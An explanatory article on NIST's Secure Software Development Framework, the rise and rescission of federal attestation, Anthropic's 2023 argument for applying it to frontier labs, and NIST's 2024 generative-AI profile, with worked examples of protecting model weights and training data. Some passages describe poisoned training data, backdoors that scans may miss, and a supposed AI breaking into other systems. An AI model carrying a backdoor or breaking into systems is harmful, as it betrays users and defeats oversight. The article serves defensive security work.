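# The NIST Secure Software Development Framework (SP 800-218) and frontier AI labs

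## What the framework asks for, and how federal attestation used it

The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is a set of recommended practices for designing, building and maintaining software so that it has fewer security flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, published version 1.1 in February 2022 as Special Publication 800-218. Private companies don't have to follow it, but for a few years, until January 2026, the federal government told its agencies to use only software whose makers attested that they followed practices drawn from it.

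A software product usually contains code libraries by outside authors, passes through compilers and build servers, and reaches customers through an update channel. Together these make up its software supply chain, and an attacker who compromises one part can reach everyone further down the chain. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, depend on such chains as much as any other software firm. They also hold model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. An attacker could copy the weights and run the model without its developer, or alter them unnoticed and change how the model behaves. Anthropic, one of these labs, urged the others in July 2023 to adopt the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), and a year later NIST published SP 800-218A, a companion to the SSDF for generative AI. Both texts are written for readers who already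 know the SSDF.

### Practices, tasks and examples

*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, 2022) describes "a core set of high-level secure software development practices" that an organization can add to its existing development method. The practices come from existing standards and industry guides. They are meant to help software producers release fewer vulnerabilities, limit the damage from those they miss, and fix root causes so that the same mistakes do not recur. The framework defines "vulnerability" broadly to include coding bugs, insecure settings, mistaken assumptions about whom to trust, and outdated risk analyses.

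In the SSDF, a practice is an outcome to reach, and a task is an action that helps reach it. Version 1.1 has 19 practices and 42 tasks in four groups.

| Group | Aim | Practices | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the Organization (PO) | People, processes and tools ready for secure development | 5 | 13 |
| Protect the Software (PS) | All components safe from tampering and unauthorized access | 3 | 4 |
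| Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) | Releases with minimal vulnerabilities | 8 | 16 |
| Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) | Remaining flaws found and fixed, similar ones prevented | 3 | 9 |

Most of the tasks concern code quality and developers' habits. The smallest group covers protection against theft and tampering, although the practice on secure development environments (PO.5) is also relevant.

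The entry for PS.1 illustrates the format of the others. It gives the practice's name, "Protect All Forms of Code from Unauthorized Access and Tampering", and explains that the practice helps prevent unauthorized changes and, where code is not public, theft. Its single task, PS.1.1, is to store source code, executable code and configuration files on the principle of least privilege, so that only authorized people, tools and services have access. The entry then lists six optional "notional implementation examples", such as keeping a history that ties every change to an individual account and having the code's owner approve changes that others make. The last column lists matching passages in older documents, including control SA-10 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls.

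The PW group has eight practices but is numbered up to PW.9 because NIST moved the contents of PW.3 elsewhere and retired the number while drafting version 1.1.

### One release, from repository to bug report

Suppose a company sells payroll software, and one of its developers is changing how the program reads spreadsheets that customers upload. PS.1.1 applies before the developer writes any code. The company keeps the payroll code in a repository that only the payroll team and its tools can open, and the developer signs each change cryptographically so that nobody can later add an edit under a colleague's name.

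A second engineer then reads the new code. Under PW.7.2, the company reviews the code against its own secure coding standards and records every problem in its issue tracker. The reviewer might notice that the program uses the file size given in the spreadsheet without checking it, a long-known flaw that can let an attacker crash a program or take it over. An automatic analysis tool might also find the flaw, and NIST's examples include both methods.

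The developer has also added an open-source library to parse the spreadsheets. Task PW.4.4 is to verify that outside components meet the company's requirements "throughout their life cycles". So the company checks whether the library has publicly known flaws that nobody has fixed, is still maintained, and has a valid digital signature. It has to keep checking after the release, because flaws in the library may become public later.

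The next step is the build, in which tools turn the source code into the program that customers install. NIST suggests doing this in a dedicated, tightly controlled environment (an example under PW.6.2). Task PS.2.1 is to give customers a way to confirm that their copy is genuine. Companies usually provide a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and a digital signature that only the holder of the company's private key can produce. The customer's operating system checks the signature before installing anything.

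A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since the company signed it, but cannot show whether someone had tampered with it before then. In the SolarWinds attack discovered in 2020, intruders planted malicious code in a network-management product during the build, and SolarWinds then signed the result with a valid signature and shipped it to customers.

To catch such a substitution, a customer needs to know the file's provenance. SP 800-218 takes its definition of provenance from SP 800-53: "the chronology of the origin, development, ownership, location, and changes" to a system and its data. It may also include the people and processes involved. Task PS.3.2 is to collect, protect and share provenance data for every component of a release, for instance in a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components.

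Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a specification that Google proposed in 2021 and the Open Source Security Foundation now maintains, makes part of this checkable by machine. An SLSA provenance record identifies the build system, the source code version, and the hash of the output file. Build level 1 requires only that the record exist. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it, so a developer cannot pass off something compiled on a private laptop as the official product. Level 3 isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing keys away from the build's own instructions, which makes the record much harder to forge from inside. The customer must still trust the build service, since an intruder who controls it could still falsify the record. SLSA is not among the references in SSDF 1.1, and PS.3.2 leaves the format open, with a stated preference for standard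 ones. Adopting SLSA is therefore one good way to carry out part of PS.3.2, but a company with a homemade log can also claim to carry it out.

Weeks after the release, an outside researcher reports that a malformed spreadsheet exposes other employees' salaries. RV.1.3 calls for the company to already have a disclosure and remediation policy and the staff to act on it. The company confirms the flaw, issues a patch with an advisory (RV.2.2), and then searches the rest of its code for the same mistake (RV.3.3).

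### Outcomes in place of a checklist

NIST deliberately did not specify how many reviewers a change needs or how quickly a patch must follow a report. On its *Secure Software Development Framework* project page, NIST describes the practices as "outcome-based", and Souppaya and colleagues write that their intention is "not to create a checklist to follow". They want one document to serve both a two-person firm and a defense contractor, in any programming language. Producers are to weigh risk, cost and feasibility, choose the practices that apply, and decide how formally to carry out each one. A team that uses no compiler, for example, has no reason to follow a practice about configuring compilers. The examples are in no order of priority, and any stated frequency, such as an annual review, is only illustrative.

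That is sensible advice for a producer, but it makes conformance hard to verify. Task PW.7.1 is to decide whether to use human code review, automatic analysis or both, "as defined by the organization". One company might pay experts to hunt for backdoors in every change while another runs a free scanner once a week, and both could report in good faith that they follow PW.7. SP 800-218 also leaves "sensitive data", "qualified person" and "well-secured" undefined, and directs each organization to supply its own definitions. It describes its practices as clear enough to avoid leaving too much open to interpretation. That may be true for an engineer deciding what to work on next, but an outside assessor has no common threshold to measure against.

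The assessor gets some help from PO.3.3, under which producers configure their tools to generate artifacts, NIST's word for evidence such as review records and build logs. An outsider can use these to check whether a company followed its own policy. The quality of the policy is still a matter of judgment, and two companies that both pass may have very different security.

### The federal mandate

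The government still based a purchasing rule on this document. On May 12, 2021, about five months after the SolarWinds discovery, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028. According to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2022), the order required the government to buy only securely developed software and directed NIST to identify the practices that would make software secure. NIST had already published a first version of the SSDF as a white paper in April 2020. It held a workshop in June 2021, received more than 150 position papers, and issued version 1.1 on February 4, 2022, with an appendix that matches each clause of section 4(e) of the order to SSDF tasks.

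OMB made the guidance mandatory on September 14, 2022, with Memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022). Its core rule, as quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Announces Requirements for Ensuring the Integrity of Software* (2022), was that agencies "must only use software provided by software producers who can attest" to following the government's specified practices. An attestation is a signed statement to that effect. A second memorandum, M-23-16 of June 2023, postponed the deadlines until a standard form existed. It also clarified that agencies needed a statement only from the producer of the finished product, not from the makers of its components.

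The standard form, known as the common form, arrived on March 11, 2024, from OMB and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024) page describes its content as "minimum secure development techniques and toolsets". Producers made four statements on it:

- They develop and build the software in secure environments, with separated systems, multi-factor authentication, encryption and monitoring.
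- They make a good-faith effort to keep their source code supply chain trustworthy.
- They maintain provenance for their own code and for third-party components, as far as feasible.
- They check for vulnerabilities with automated tools or comparable processes, and run a program for handling reports of them.

These statements follow particular clauses of the executive order, so they cover only part of the SSDF. NIST's appendix gives an idea of what they leave out. Twelve of the 42 tasks match only a general clause of section 4(e), to which NIST assigns every practice. These twelve include threat modeling (PW.1.1), security training (PO.2.2) and root cause analysis (RV.3.1).

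The copy of the form that NASA (2024) gave its suppliers must be signed by the chief executive, or by an employee whom the chief executive designates and who has authority to bind the company. A willfully false answer could be a federal crime. According to Mondaq's *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors*, a producer could attach an assessment from an outside firm instead of signing. The firm had to be certified by FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services, or approved in writing by an agency official. The Department of Commerce's *Procurement Memorandum 2024-08* (2024) describes a further option for a producer that could not attest to everything, a plan of action and milestones listing the practices it did not yet follow and the dates by which it would.

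For most producers, then, the government had a signed form but no supporting evidence. Biden tried to change this on January 16, 2025, four days before leaving office. Executive Order 14144 started work on contract rules that would have made producers submit machine-readable attestations with supporting artifacts, and it assigned CISA to check them. President Trump removed those provisions in June 2025 with Executive Order 14306, but kept an instruction to NIST to update the SSDF. The signed form remained in place for another seven months.

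### The rescission and the argument over burden

OMB withdrew M-22-18 and M-23-16 on January 23, 2026, in Memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). Its director, Russell Vought, wrote that the old policy had "imposed unproven and burdensome software accounting processes", had put compliance ahead of real investment in security, and had neglected insecure hardware. Each agency must still keep an inventory of its software and hardware and set assurance policies to match its own risks. It may continue to use the common form and may write contracts that entitle it to an SBOM on request. The memorandum lists SP 800-218 as one of three references for further information. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) notes that compliance with SP 800-218 had previously been mandatory for agencies. OMB objected to the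 paperwork around the SSDF, and the memorandum does not criticize the practices themselves.

SAFECode, an industry association whose guides NIST had used as sources for the SSDF, disagreed, writing that it "didn't find the attestation especially burdensome". It said a company with a mature security program would almost certainly meet the requirements already and would only have to state that it did, without producing a document about its process. SAFECode complained instead that the form covered only a subset of the SSDF.

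Neither side offered numbers. OMB did not estimate how many hours producers spent on the form or give an example of security work that it displaced. SAFECode drew on the experience of firms with mature programs, for which the form was bound to be little work, and a small supplier might have found it harder. The form took little work because it demanded no proof, but the lack of proof also gave agencies little basis for telling careful producers from careless ones. This gives some support to OMB's word "unproven", though not to "burdensome".

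SAFECode makes a stronger case about what comes next. One attestation was valid for the whole government, and agencies could rely on it without using scarce expertise to write their own requirements. If each agency now writes its own rules, vendors will have to prepare a separate package for each, and OMB will have increased the accounting it set out to cut. SAFECode urged agencies to base any new requirements on the SSDF, and pointed to a Defense Department guidebook that already does. It is hard to tell how many agencies will follow that advice. The White House list of OMB memoranda, as it stood after June 24, 2026, included no later memorandum whose title suggests a replacement for M-26-05.

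### The draft of version 1.2

Meanwhile, NIST had carried out the instruction that Executive Order 14306 kept. It published a draft of *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) on December 17, 2025, and took comments until January 30, 2026, a week after OMB dropped the mandate. The draft adds two practices with seven tasks between them, which would bring the totals to 21 practices and 49 tasks.

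PO.6 is a plan for continuous improvement. Its examples include moving to programming languages that rule out whole classes of error, and revisiting past decisions not to patch a flaw. PS.4 covers updates that are "robust and reliable". A producer would test each update on setups like those of its customers, release it in stages, and ensure that a failed update rolls back to the last working version. Staged release is a defense against failures like the one in July 2024, when a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. By covering failures that involve no attacker, PS.4 extends the "Protect" group from tampering to accidental breakage.

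Booth and colleagues also delete the appendix that matched SSDF tasks to Executive Order 14028. An agency that keeps the common form and wants to trace the form's statements to individual tasks would still need version 1.1.

Slides from NIST set March 31, 2026, as the target for a final version 1.2, but version 1.1 was still the latest final version when NIST last updated its project page on April 13, 2026. NIST appears not to have announced a final version 1.2 since. A company that commits to the SSDF today is therefore committing to the 2022 text, the same text that NIST adapted for generative AI in SP 800-218A.

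## Anthropic's case for applying the framework to frontier models

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, a short post dated July 25, 2023, argued that future models could disrupt economies and national security, so labs must secure them to levels "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies". It recommended two-party control, under which nobody at a lab can reach a critical system alone. Separately, it recommended that labs develop their models under the SSDF and SLSA, which it called the "gold-standard" for secure development.

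Recommending the SSDF is a little at odds with that opening demand, because NIST wrote the framework for every kind of software producer. Anthropic seems to have meant it as a minimum, since it added that labs would need to go further as models became more capable.

### Two-party control

Anthropic describes two-party control as a system design in which no one has standing access to the most important environments. Anyone who needs access must ask a coworker for it, give a business reason, and accept a time limit.

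Many companies give engineers administrator accounts that work at all hours. Under two-party control, an engineer who needs to fix a fault on the cluster where a model is training instead files a request explaining why. A colleague reviews the reason and approves access that expires after, for example, two hours. An intruder who uses the engineer's stolen password outside that period would also have to deceive or compromise a second person, as would an engineer who has taken a bribe.

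Anthropic wanted this rule on every system that labs use to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. It compared the rule to bank vaults that open only with two keys, and to review requirements in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance. It wrote that large technology companies already work this way to stop their most advanced attackers and reduce the risk from insiders, and that small labs could too. The post gives no cost estimate or case history to support this. The vault comparison may also make the scheme look better than it is. Staff open a vault a few times a day, but researchers might need a training cluster constantly, and a colleague who approves forty requests in a morning will probably stop reading the reasons for them.

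Following the SSDF would not give a lab this control. One of NIST's examples under PS.1.1 is to have code owners approve other people's changes to their code, but an administrator who copies a weights file changes no code. The control still depends on secure software development, because the system that handles access requests is software, and an attacker who can slip a change into it can approve any request. Anthropic acknowledged that two-party control relies on a range of other security practices.

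### How far training a model resembles building software

Anthropic wrote that the SSDF and SLSA are "largely translatable" to models because producing and deploying a model is "almost identical to building software and then deploying it".

Much of a lab's work fits this description. Researchers write scripts to filter data, run them with open-source libraries, and launch training jobs through ordinary scheduling software. Other engineers write the code that serves the finished model to customers. A malicious library could read the model's weights during training, just as a malicious spreadsheet library could read salaries in the payroll program described earlier. Code review, dependency checks and controlled build environments are as useful for this work as for other software development.

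The analogy is weaker for the model itself. A compiler turns source code into a program by fixed rules, so an engineer who doubts the program can read the source and, with some care, rebuild the program and compare the results. A model's source code defines its architecture and training procedure, but its behavior depends on weights produced by a long computation over a huge body of data. Repeating that computation would be very expensive, and small differences in the order of arithmetic can produce different weights even from the same code and data. A reviewer also can't find a backdoor by reading the weights, the way the reviewer of the payroll code found an unchecked file size.

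NIST made much the same distinction a year later in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), a profile that adapts the SSDF to generative AI. Booth and colleagues accept that the usual methods of tracking versions and lineage suit the code defining a model's architecture. But the final weights "are defined only after the model is trained and fine-tuned", and at that stage developers run into limits in tracking how they collected data, processed it and trained on it. They advise organizations to apply secure practices fully where they can, to go as far as possible elsewhere, and to document whatever remains uncovered. The advice to document gaps would make little sense if training were almost identical to a software build.

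Another difficulty is that Booth and colleagues leave the deployment and operation of AI systems out of scope, as SSDF 1.1 does. The framework therefore offers little guidance on the second half of Anthropic's comparison, even though a lab's weights may stay on serving machines for months after training ends. "Almost identical" is too strong a claim for the model itself, though "largely translatable" is fair for the code around it.

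Anthropic may have recognized this, because it also asked NIST to extend the SSDF to model development. It called the combination of SSDF and SLSA practices a "secure model development framework". Whether or not the post had any influence, President Biden ordered NIST to write such a companion to the SSDF three months later, in Executive Order 14110, and NIST produced the AI profile in response.

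### What a chain of custody would prove

Anthropic also claimed that the SSDF and SLSA together give every deployed AI system a chain of custody, meaning that one can "tie back a deployed model to the company that developed it". This is narrower than the term's meaning in a criminal court, where it refers to a record of everyone who has handled a piece of evidence.

A digital signature on the weights file helps an operator verify where a model came from and whether anyone has changed it. The lab computes a hash of the finished file and signs it with a private key. Before a server loads the model, it computes the hash again and checks it against the signature. If the two match, the operator knows that someone with the lab's key signed the file and that no one has altered it since. If an attacker breaks into a hosting company and swaps in an altered model, the server will not load it, provided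 that the server is set to refuse files that don't match and the attacker hasn't disabled the check or stolen the key.

The signature does not show that the training data were clean. If someone plants poisoned documents in the data before training begins, the lab will train on them, see nothing unusual and sign the result in good faith. SolarWinds similarly signed a product that intruders had already tampered with. An SLSA provenance record can help a little, since it could list the training code, the starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and the hashes of the data files. If investigators later find a poisoned file, they can use the record to work out which models were trained on it. But a hash identifies a file without showing whether its contents are safe, and the record is only as complete as the lab's tracking, a limitation that Booth and colleagues identify.

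A signature also does not show whether anyone has copied the weights. A stolen weights file is identical to the original, so its signature remains valid. The thief doesn't need the signature to run the model, because the thief's own servers won't check it. If the thief fine-tunes the copy, its weights will no longer match the signature, which then can't link the copy to the lab.

The chain-of-custody claim is therefore sound within the scope Anthropic gave it. A chain of custody helps customers who want to know whose model they are running, and it makes tampering after release much harder to hide. It does almost nothing to protect against the theft of a powerful model, the danger described at the start of the post, so labs would have to rely on access controls such as the two-party rule.

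### Procurement as a substitute for regulation

Anthropic thought that many of its measures could start as voluntary and that governments might later make them compulsory, beginning with their own purchasing. Many labs run their models on computers owned by a few American cloud providers, which also sell to the government. Anthropic therefore thought that purchasing conditions on AI companies and cloud providers would have an effect "similar to broad market regulation", and that the government could impose them before any regulation was ready.

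Anthropic's precedent was Executive Order 14028, the 2021 order behind the federal attestation. Anthropic wrote that software companies had "invested heavily" in meeting the SSDF to keep their federal contracts, but gave no figures. OMB had postponed the attestation deadlines the month before, and the standard form was still more than seven months away, so any such investment was preparation for a requirement that hardly anyone had yet had to meet. SAFECode's later remark that mature companies would almost certainly comply already doesn't support Anthropic's argument either, because if it is right, the rule gave large vendors little reason to change.

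The argument weakened further in January 2026, when OMB withdrew the mandate less than two years after the form appeared. Because OMB had created the duty by memorandum, it could end it the same way, without a vote in Congress or the public comment process that repealing a regulation normally involves. Anthropic was right that purchasing rules can come into force sooner than regulation, but a new administration can also drop them more quickly.

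Even if the mandate returned, the cloud part of the argument would still have a problem, because a cloud provider's attestation covered only the provider's own product. The provider could truthfully attest that it built its storage service securely while a lab renting that service trained models with unreviewed code and gave fifty researchers permanent access to the weights. To reach such a lab, the government would have to make cloud providers impose security terms on their customers, which Anthropic did not propose. Labs do benefit from running on well-built infrastructure, as Anthropic noted, and a lab that itself sells to the government would face the purchasing conditions directly. For other labs, it is hard to see how the effect would resemble regulation.

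### Rules that now reach the labs

No law or accord that applies to frontier labs today appears to require the SSDF by name, but several call for some of the same practices in other words.

The closest match to Anthropic's procurement idea is section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. It directs the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as theft, tampering, compromised supply chains and insiders, and to include the requirements in its contracts. The department is supposed to build on existing cybersecurity frameworks, so it could use the SSDF but does not have to. OMB cannot withdraw a statute by memorandum, so this duty should be harder to undo than the attestation was. However, the duty falls on the department, and a lab will have to meet only the requirements in its own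 contract.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, binds the largest developers whether or not they sell to any government. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer and how it incorporates national and international standards. A lab could therefore face a penalty under SB 53 for ignoring the SSDF, but only if it had committed to the SSDF in its safety framework.

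The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more detailed security provisions. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the EU AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. Signatories agree to protect stored weights, restrict access to them and guard against insiders. These commitments are closer to two-party control than to the many SSDF tasks about code quality, and the code of practice sets them out as its own objectives.

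Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and a committee of independent board members. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set common safety standards.

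For most producers, the federal attestation lacked an outside auditor. But the controls in Mascellino's account mainly concern what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it breaks into other systems. They don't cover how a lab builds its software or keeps others from stealing its weights. The standards the companies work out at their meetings could still cover these subjects, and the SSDF would be an obvious source.

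### Anthropic's own commitments since 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its public statement of how it manages catastrophic risks from its models. The first version, from September 2023, included both of the July recommendations. For models that would need the next level of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic planned to follow "specifications like SSDF and SLSA", enforce cryptographic signatures at deployment, and require multi-party controls against insiders.

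When Anthropic replaced that version in October 2024, it also published a non-binding list of planned ASL-3 controls, which Anthropic (2026) still keeps on its page about the policy. The list kept the recommendation for two-party control almost unchanged. Staff would get only temporary access to model weights, and only with a justification, a prompt on a hardware security device and another employee's approval. The list included SLSA as an example of a framework for securing software builds but did not mention the SSDF, although some items, such as scanning outside packages for known flaws, closely match SSDF tasks.

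Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains a much weaker promise about the SSDF than the one from 2023. The framework appears near the end of a long list of guidance that Anthropic would align with "where appropriate", alongside a RAND study on securing weights and NIST's SP 800-53.

Version 2.2 also narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop. It covered employees with no access to systems that process weights, but excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access. Those who can request access are the people two-party control is meant to restrain. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the weapons risk that ASL-3 addressed was large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen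 through a jailbreak than through theft, and few employees were capable of theft anyway. Anthropic's standard therefore no longer depended on stopping these insiders, though this does not mean that Anthropic gave up two-party control.

Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and seems to be the latest, mentions neither the SSDF nor SLSA. In it, Anthropic explains that specific lists of controls for future models had proved "overly rigid", and that it now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make about risk and the attackers that argument should cover. This is a reasonable objection to a checklist but a less convincing reason to drop the SSDF, which NIST designed as a set of outcomes so that nobody would use it as a checklist.

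The omission is also weak evidence about what Anthropic's engineers do. The company has said that it will maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, and it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Version 3.4 is also more demanding about insiders than its predecessor in one respect. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate the work of top research teams, developers be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, could not use it to cause a catastrophe. This recommendation is for the whole industry, though, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own.

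Anthropic's proposals to governments have moved in a similar direction. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) asks for a law requiring large developers to maintain a security program that covers weights, training infrastructure and internal development processes. Developers would describe the program publicly in general terms, hire or assemble teams to attack their own defenses, and tell a government agency what kinds of weaknesses those tests found. They would also report any theft or malicious modification of weights within 15 days. The security provisions do not mention the SSDF. Developers would certify each year that they had complied with their safety frameworks, and would face civil penalties for material misrepresentation. This resembles the old federal attestation, except that each company would write the framework it certifies compliance with.

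In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed five principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed at which AI improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Secure development is not a separate principle. The embedded evaluators are outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has already begun to work with them. They may well make labs more honest about risk, but they also increase the number of people whose access a lab has to control, which is another reason to require a second person's approval before anyone can access the model weights.

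## The 2024 profile for generative AI, SP 800-218A

SP 800-218A is a Community Profile, which NIST defines as a baseline of SSDF practices and tasks "enhanced to address a particular use case". The use case here is the development of generative AI. The profile repeats the tasks of SSDF version 1.1 and adds advice about AI to most of them. It omits the implementation examples, which is one reason Booth and colleagues warn readers not to use it without SP 800-218. Any industry could write its own profile, but as of April 2026 NIST knew of none by outside groups.

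### Origin and standing

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on October 30, 2023. Section 4.1(a) directed NIST to write a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. One of its examples is helping non-experts make biological weapons.

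NIST held a workshop on January 17, 2024, where developers and security specialists suggested how to adapt the SSDF's tasks. Booth and colleagues published a draft on April 29, took comments until June 2, and released the final text on July 26.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Another order that month directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one (Federal Register, 2025). The profile appears to have survived that review. NIST had issued it under a 2014 statute on federal information security, which the revocation did not affect, and following it was voluntary. NIST still listed it as final in April 2026. Version 1.2 of the SSDF could make the profile outdated sooner than political changes do, since the draft adds two practices missing from the profile, which was written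 for version 1.1.

### Audiences, priorities and three grades of advice

SP 800-218A has three audiences. AI model producers develop their own models, AI system producers build software on top of a model, and AI system acquirers buy the result. A frontier lab that sells a chatbot is both a model producer and a system producer. An acquirer can sign an agreement with its suppliers that states who carries out each task and how each party will attest to having done so. The agreement could cover the AI tasks, which the federal attestation form never did.

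Each task has a priority. "High" means critically important to the security of model development compared with other tasks, "medium" means that it directly supports that security, and "low" means that it is useful but generally no more important than most others. Of the 48 tasks, 21 are high, 22 medium and 5 low. Organizations are supposed to use these ratings as a starting point for setting their own.

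There are three kinds of advice under a task. A recommendation is something an organization should do, a consideration is something it should consider doing, and a note only adds information. Each item's label shows its kind, so PS.1.1.R4 is the fourth recommendation under task PS.1.1 and PS.1.1.C1 is the first consideration. A lab that discusses a consideration and decides against it has still followed it. Recommendations are not binding either, since organizations may adapt or omit any item according to risk. Ten tasks have no AI-specific advice.

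### The new tasks

The profile adds one practice, PW.3, which covers the integrity of training data and uses a number that version 1.1 left vacant. It also adds six tasks, three of them under PW.3.

| Task | What an organization would do | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| PO.5.3 | Continuously monitor how software behaves in development environments | High |
| PS.1.2 | Protect training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data from unauthorized access and modification | High |
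| PS.1.3 | Protect model weights and configuration parameters in the same way | High |
| PW.3.1 | Analyze data for poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before use | High |
| PW.3.2 | Track where data came from, and document which data have no known origin | Medium |
| PW.3.3 | Include adversarial samples in training and testing data | Medium |

Most of these follow from Booth and colleagues' point in the introduction that AI blurs the boundary "between system code and system data". An attacker who can edit a model's training data can change its behavior without touching any code. SP 800-218A therefore renames practice PS.1 to cover data as well as code.

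In PW.3.2, Booth and colleagues accept that developers cannot always verify the provenance of training data, but want them at least to record where it is missing. A model trained on text from the open web, for example, will have learned from many pages whose authors nobody can identify. PW.3.3 concerns inputs designed to make a model fail. Training on such inputs can teach the model to withstand them, but they are risky to keep in a dataset, and a recommendation under the task calls for controls on their use.

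Booth and colleagues also reworded several existing tasks. PS.3.2, which covers provenance data for each release, now mentions SLSA as one way to carry out the task. This small change links the SSDF to SLSA, and Anthropic had recommended the two together.

### How the profile treats model weights

Weights come up mainly under two tasks. PS.1.1 is about storing code on the principle of least privilege, and the profile extends it to models, weights and reward models, which score a model's outputs during training. The task's fourth recommendation is to "permit indirect access only to model weights". The profile does not define indirect access. A natural reading is that researchers may send prompts to a model, or start jobs that use it, through a service that holds the weights file and returns only results, so that nobody can open or copy the file. The stricter PS.1.1.C1 suggests that labs consider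 preventing all human access to weights. Training jobs would then write the file and other programs would read it.

That rule would be hard for a research company to follow. People who study how a model works often want to inspect or alter the weights directly, and a lab would have to build tools that let them do so without giving them the weights file. The work of building them may explain why this item is only a consideration.

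PS.1.3 covers model weights specifically. Booth and colleagues recommend that labs store weights apart from training data, monitor them continuously, and restrict access during development. They also recommend "additional risk-proportionate cybersecurity practices", such as encryption, cryptographic hashes, digital signatures, multi-party authorization and air-gapped environments.

These five measures do different things. Encryption makes a stolen disk useless to a thief who lacks the key. Hashes and signatures expose tampering but do not stop copying. Multi-party authorization is NIST's name for what Anthropic calls two-party control. An air gap, a physical separation from outside networks, would keep out most remote intruders, but a lab could hardly serve customers from air-gapped systems. Because the list is only illustrative, a lab could encrypt and hash its weights, let each engineer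 on the training team decrypt them alone, and still reasonably claim to have followed this item.

Anthropic had taken a firmer position a year earlier, calling two-party control "necessary" for frontier models. They disagree partly because Booth and colleagues wrote for every producer of generative AI, including companies that publish their weights, and they recommend monitoring confidentiality "for closed models only". It would be odd to require a second person's approval to open a file that the public can download. But for a frontier lab with secret weights, listing two-party control as one of five options is weak advice, and Anthropic's position is better.

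In another respect the profile is stricter than Anthropic's post. Its indirect-access rule would keep an engineer from ever reaching the weights file, whereas two-party control lets an engineer with an approved request into the sensitive environment, where they could misuse the next two hours. The two measures also work well together, because a lab that bars people from its weights still has administrators who can change the software that enforces the bar, and their requests most need a second person's approval.

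The profile protects models less after training, because deployment is out of its scope. One recommendation under PS.1.1 calls for minimal access to models wherever they are "stored or executed", which a careful lab could apply to the servers that run the model for customers. But the access restriction in PS.1.3 applies only during development, and no task covers securing those servers.

### Following one checkpoint

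Suppose a lab training a language model saves a checkpoint every few hours, and checkpoint 40 eventually becomes the released model.

The lab starts with its data, which consist of a licensed collection of medical articles and a large amount of text from the web. Under PW.4.4, it verifies the integrity and provenance of the licensed collection, as it would for an outside code library. Under PW.3.1, it looks for signs of poisoning, such as thousands of near-identical pages that pair an unusual phrase with the same strange advice, and filters them out. Under PW.3.2, it records where each batch came from. These steps would produce a hash for each file, a report from the filter, and a list of material with no known origin. Once the data are in storage, PS.1.2 applies, and the evidence is a log of who opened the files and regular checks that the hashes still match.

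During training, the lab separates the cluster from its other systems (PO.5.1) and watches for unusual activity (PO.5.3). If a process starts reading earlier checkpoints when no scheduled job needs them, the monitoring tool should raise an alert. The lab would keep the alert and a record of how staff responded.

The training job then saves checkpoint 40, and PS.1.1 and PS.1.3 apply from this moment. A lab that takes them seriously would have the job encrypt the file, record its hash, and put it in a store that staff cannot browse. The evidence would be the hash, the access log and, if the lab uses multi-party authorization, the approved requests. Some common formats for model weights can carry code that runs when someone loads the file. Under PW.6.1, Booth and colleagues suggest that developers consider safer formats, but they give the task a low priority.

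Before release, the lab scans the checkpoint for malware and backdoors (PW.7.2) and has a red team attack the model (PW.8.2). If it then fine-tunes the model to fix what the team found, it should test again because the weights have changed. The lab would then have scan results, a test report and a list of resolved issues. The backdoor scan results are the weakest of these records. Booth and colleagues write that some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly, so a clean result is good evidence that the lab ran a scan but much weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor.

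At release, the lab signs the model (PS.2.1), archives it with a description of the whole training process (PS.3.1), and compiles a provenance record that includes the training libraries and pipelines (PS.3.2).

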